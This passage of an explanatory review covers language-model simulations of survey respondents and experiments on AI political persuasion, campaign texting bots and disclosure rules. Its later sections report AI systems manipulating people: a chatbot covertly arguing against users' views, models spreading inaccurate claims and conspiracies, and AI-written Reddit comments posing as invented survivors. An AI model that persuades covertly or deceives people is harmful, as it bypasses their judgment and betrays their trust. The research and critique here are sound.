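Busby and his colleagues have become more careful. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle and colleagues argue that studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Their own study looked at averages and relationships, while others looked at the spread of answers or at narrow subgroups. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. They also argue that success in one task does not carry over to a similar one, so a researcher can't cite the 2022 paper as proof that a new simulation works.

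They recommend checking the model in every study. Researchers should say in advance what they want to learn and what would count as good enough, then report the exact model, date, settings and prompt, and any attempts that failed. This adds the thresholds that the 2022 criteria lacked, although each research team still sets its own.

The paper is less convincing on how to interpret failure. Argyle and colleagues say that one success shows a potential ability, while one failure doesn't show that language models lack it, because a better prompt or model might have worked. The logic is correct, but in practice it could let supporters explain away any number of bad results, though the team does warn researchers against endlessly adjusting prompts for an improvement that may never come.

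Lyman and colleagues examined one reason these simulations fail, the alignment training that turns a raw language model into a polite assistant. They compared six open models before and after this training. The raw models moralized about 1 percent of the time when asked to complete a statement of opinion in character, and the aligned models did so about 40 percent of the time. A third of the prompts described a person who disliked some group, but only 9 percent of the aligned models' answers contained anything negative, even with the best prompting approach tried.

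When the researchers repeated the four-word study, the raw models were too negative about the parties and the aligned ones too positive. Real respondents were harsher about Republicans than about Democrats, and alignment training shrank that gap. But aligned models followed instructions better and mentioned social groups about as often as people did. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind is always better. Work outside the team points to a related loss. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* tested whether simulated people differ in their ideas of animals and US politicians as real people do.

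These simulations erred in different directions, which makes a standard correction difficult. ChatGPT in 2023 exaggerated the hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Lyman's aligned models were too positive about both parties, and Verasight's simulation made the two parties' voters too similar. A researcher can't know which way a new simulation will be wrong without surveying some real people.

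In 2022 the team proposed using silicon samples "prior to or in the absence of human data," once a model had been shown to work on a topic. If every use now needs its own check, a simulation is hardest to trust where there are no human answers to compare it with, and this is the main difficulty with the method. *Beyond the Mean* explores using a small pilot survey of real people to correct a simulation of many more. A rough simulation may still be worth the money for drafting questions or finding hypotheses to test, since the four-word study cost $29 to run on GPT-3. I would not say the same about estimating what the public thinks.

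### Manipulation and synthetic polls

The 2022 paper ends with a warning that models with this much fidelity could help people target groups for misinformation, manipulation and fraud. A scammer could test hundreds of versions of a message on simulated retirees and send only the most promising. The errors described above offer limited protection, because a manipulator doesn't need a representative sample or an accurate percentage. They need only a few messages that work, and they would soon learn which ones do from the responses of real victims.

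Polling firms have a more ordinary motive, which is that surveys are slow and expensive. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans who get a pollster's call or text complete an interview, according to Morris and colleagues. Verasight (2025) noted that some start-ups offering AI respondents already had high valuations. By early June 2026, Gallup had announced that it was researching the technology, and other survey companies had launched products. Gallup's research doesn't show that it has replaced interviews, but a published figure from a simulation would look just like one from a poll unless the firm disclosed the difference.

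Researchers are still working out standards. The working group that SAIL convened at the American Political Science Association's 2025 meeting aimed to begin developing shared rules for disclosure, replication and testing models on specific tasks. A roundtable at the Southern Political Science Association in 2026 had similar aims. Both efforts concern academic research, so campaigns and polling companies would be free to ignore any rules they produce.

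It is also unclear whether the people whose data was used in the simulations agreed to this. Verasight's profiles came from the American Community Survey, which federal law requires people to answer. One profile describes a Black man in South Carolina, aged 45 to 64, with a household income under $25,000. The statistical models then classified him as a "very liberal" independent who did not vote in 2024. The harm to him is slight, because the Census files are anonymous and nobody claims that the simulation reveals his opinions. The harm could be greater with a "digital twin" built from a long interview, because it is meant to answer as a particular person would.

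### Speaking for citizens

Even an accurate simulation that everyone has consented to might be the wrong thing to use. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions but could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people seek information, argue and hold leaders to account. They say some parts of democracy have value apart from their results, and automating those parts would lose that value. They also think that where power is unequal and moral disagreement is deep, people need fair and transparent procedures to settle their differences.

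Their review includes projects that go well beyond polling. In one, researchers trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for those people in collective decisions. In another, GPT-4 helped write statements meant to represent participants' opinions on abortion policy, and 84 percent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally."

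That second result seriously challenges anyone who objects to such systems only because they are inaccurate. But those participants could read the statement and reject it, whereas a citizen whose model simply votes has no such chance and can't be persuaded by an argument that comes up along the way. Correctly predicting someone's vote also doesn't give that person the reasons that reciprocity calls for.

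By this reasoning, using a silicon sample to write a clearer survey question is harmless, but letting one cast votes is not. A synthetic poll given to a legislator is harder to judge, because it has no formal power but can replace a survey in which people would have spoken for themselves. Surveys matter most to those who never march, donate or write to Congress. GPT-3's predictions were weaker for people with little interest in politics and worst for independents, so a simulated poll could be least reliable for the people who most depend on surveys to be heard.

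## AI persuasion and its use in campaigns

Busby's team designed its rewording assistant to leave people's opinions unchanged. In two experiments in May 2024, the team instead used GPT-4 to try to argue people out of their views on immigration and on politics in the classroom. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring the argument to the reader nor holding a conversation made a clear difference. In newer studies, better models have moved opinions several times as far. Campaigns used similar chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, but there is much less evidence that the texts changed anyone's vote.

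### Four ways to make the case

The team wanted to test two popular theories of persuasion. One, the idea behind microtargeting, holds that an argument works better when the persuader fits it to the listener's traits and beliefs. The other, the elaboration likelihood model, holds that opinions change more, and for longer, when people think hard about an argument. Both theories are hard to test with human persuaders, because someone who tailors an argument also brings a personality and takes time to write. A language model can change one feature of a message and keep the rest roughly constant.

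The immigration experiment had 1,862 participants and the schools experiment had 1,819. Everyone answered three policy questions, and GPT-4 then argued against the view they had expressed. (People with neutral views could get either side, though a programming error gave all of them the pro-immigration case in the first experiment.) The team randomly assigned each person to a control condition about board games or to one of four treatments:

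- **Generic message:** GPT-4 wrote one message making the strongest case it could to anybody.
- **Microtargeted message:** GPT-4 wrote one message after receiving the person's age, religion, occupation, party and other details. The prompt told it to use these details without mentioning them.
- **Direct argument:** GPT-4 made its case over a six-turn conversation and responded to what the person wrote.
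- **Motivational interview:** GPT-4 borrowed a counseling technique and spent six turns asking questions that might lead people to their own reasons for changing their minds. The prompt told it not to introduce new arguments.

Suppose a retired nurse wants less immigration. The nurse might read in the generic message that immigrants help the economy grow, and in the microtargeted one about hospitals that can't find staff. In the direct argument, the AI would answer the nurse's objections. In the interview, it might ask about immigrants the nurse had worked with.

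Argyle and colleagues predicted that the four would be increasingly persuasive in that order, ending with the interview. But the first three had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest, with no clear effect on immigration views. Willingness to vote for a candidate who took GPT-4's side followed a similar pattern.

### What the experiments could miss

The team calculated that the experiments could reliably detect differences between treatments of about 1.5 points or more. The effects were also small, so a microtargeted message would have to do much better than a generic one for the experiments to reliably detect the difference. If the generic message moved people by 3 points, the microtargeted one would have to move them by 4.5. The results are good evidence that personal data doesn't give a persuader an enormous advantage, but they don't rule out a gain of 10 or 20 percent,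 which would be worthwhile to a campaign if tailoring cost almost nothing.

The team also acknowledges that it tried only one kind of tailoring, based mostly on demographics and political leanings. Personal information that is harder to get might matter more. Participants answered the final questions right after a single encounter, so the experiments could not test whether thinking harder makes a change of mind last longer, which is half of what the elaboration theory claims.

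### Closer opinions without more respect

After the persuasion attempt, the team measured democratic reciprocity with questions from the gun-law study. People who had moved toward their opponents on immigration did not respect those opponents any more than before. Reciprocity clearly rose only in the two kinds of conversation about schools. The team suggests that it rose there because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of diversity, which made respect for opponents part of its case. This explanation fits the direct arguments better than the interviews, in which GPT-4 was supposed to leave the arguments to the participant.

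The rewording assistant had raised reciprocity without changing opinions, whereas GPT-4 changed opinions but did not reliably raise reciprocity. Argyle and colleagues conclude that better arguments alone probably won't end hostility between the parties. That is plausible, but these experiments are a weak test of it because opinions barely moved. If reciprocity grew half as much as agreement did, a 3-point change in opinion would raise it by only 1.5 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. A model that moved opinions by 10 points or more would allow a much better test.

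Participants also became more moderate because of the study's design, which had GPT-4 argue against their existing views. A campaign has no reason to moderate its own supporters' views, and might prefer to make those supporters angrier.

### Why newer studies find larger effects

The microtargeting result has held up well. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed politics with 19 models. Opinions moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and personalizing the arguments added little.

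The result on conversation has held up less well. In the same British experiment, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single messages. Limited precision may explain part of the conflict. For a 3-point effect, an advantage of that size would be 1.2 to 1.6 points, close to the smallest difference Busby's team could detect. But precision can't explain all of it, because the team's single messages sometimes did better than its conversations.

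A more interesting explanation comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They set recent models from four companies against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of these conversations were about British policy issues, and the average changes in opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political, were:

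| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had picked the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 top prize. They lost to the AI, and lost again after coaching in which they practiced against it and looked at what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

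The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write so quickly. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more.

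If conversation persuades mainly by letting the model present more facts, that would explain a lot about the 2025 experiments. Busby's team deliberately kept the arguments similar across treatments, and checked that GPT-4 had made much the same case in each, so they should have found little benefit from conversation. The interview, which offered no new arguments, should have done worst, and it did. Both teams could therefore be right, since taking turns may add little by itself even if a long conversation with a well-informed model adds a good deal.

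Another experiment supports this. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) told Claude to listen, build rapport and show compassion. Its conversations were no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. Claude wrote 281 words over a typical conversation, fewer than Hackenburg's models wrote in a single reply.

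Still, nobody has tested this explanation directly on the 2025 experiments. GPT-4 was an older model, its conversations lasted a few minutes at most, compared with a median of 14, and immigration may be a harder subject than the issues the debaters chose. Effect sizes are also hard to compare across different questions and scales.

### Getting people to listen

Researchers in all these experiments paid people to attend to the messages. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most AI studies measure only the second step.

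In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. It moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

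This result is the best evidence so far against the most alarming predictions. But it covers only one policy, and the chatbot raised that policy only when the conversation gave it an opening. A more aggressive chatbot might steer users toward the subject. A shift of one percentage point could also matter if a company did this to a hundred million people before a close election. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a 13-point shift in a paid experiment as a forecast of what happens when people use a chatbot for recipes and homework.

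Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of their chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. A campaign that reached people in October would lose much less of its effect by election day than one that reached them in spring.

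Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate comes from a simulation, and the underlying experiments measured opinions about policies rather than votes. The researchers also found that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more television time but can't easily find more people who want to talk to a chatbot.

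### Campaign texts

Campaigns have started using AI chatbots to text with voters. A human usually writes the first message, and a bot takes over when somebody replies. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, builds its bots from a candidate's website, past remarks and favorite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). It worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of 100 by July 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) features Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to make voters feel that someone was listening.

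Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a competing firm, gave some figures to Javaid for NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). About 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. So between 0.5 and 2 percent of the people contacted have a conversation of any length. The average effect on everyone contacted is roughly:

average change = share who have a real conversation × change among those people

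Even if the bot moved all of those people by 13 points, the average shift would be only 0.07 to 0.26 points. People who reply to campaign texts may also be unusually interested in politics and have firmer opinions than paid survey participants, or they may already support the candidate.

The bots also record what voters care about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. This second purpose of the texts may be easier to achieve than the first. Santalucia described it as listening on a scale that campaigns had never managed before. Some voters may welcome that, but a person who tells a bot about their medical bills may not realize that the campaign is also using their answers for market research.

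A campaign can pay to show people an advertisement made with AI, so it doesn't need them to reply. But the advertisement is a single message, so it lacks any persuasive effect that a conversation would add.

Customer numbers and reply rates show that campaigns use the technology, but not whether it works. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in studies, we should have seen its effects by now, and we haven't. The argument is reasonable, though a shift of a fraction of a percentage point would be almost impossible to detect in an election result. A campaign could test whether the technology works by texting a random half of its list and surveying everyone afterward. The companies' clients prefer to keep their use of AI quiet, so the public may not learn the results.

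Campaigns may need to move people to act as well as change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI led people to sign petitions and donate money. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that led to action, and presenting many facts was less effective at prompting action than at changing opinions.

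### Persuasion and deception

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. By that standard, a bot that makes an honest case for a candidate is doing what campaign volunteers have always done. Inventing a quotation from the candidate's opponent would be manipulation, even if it changed no votes.

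The findings on factual claims make the line harder to apply. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when the AI was making things up. A reader who gets 37 claims in 14 minutes is free to check them, but hardly anyone will. Earlier work had found that AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that it could also talk people into them. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its power to mislead, which is encouraging, but this safeguard depends on whoever writes the instructions choosing to include it.

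Deception can also be about who is speaking. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the target's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history. In April 2025, the forum's moderators told users what had happened, and the researchers dropped their plans to publish after a public outcry. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics in the comments.

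Users of that forum had agreed to have their minds changed, but not to take part in an experiment, be profiled by a model, or hear a survivor's story that the model had made up. A made-up experience is also a bad reason to change one's mind, because other people can't check it and it feels cruel to question it. In the experiments by Busby's team, by contrast, participants consented beforehand and the researchers explained the study to them at the end. The participants did not know in advance that GPT-4 was using their personal details to write to them, but that is a much smaller deception.

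California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message when they are talking to a virtual assistant. This disclosure respects people's right to know, but it may not make them much harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot that identified itself as AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose seems to matter more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot was less persuasive when participants saw a card disclosing its intent to persuade and its exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning also helped.

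Anyone who gets a text from a candidate can guess what the candidate wants. The purpose is much harder to guess when a general-purpose chatbot includes an argument in an answer about household budgets. Its users would learn nothing new from a label that reads only "AI".
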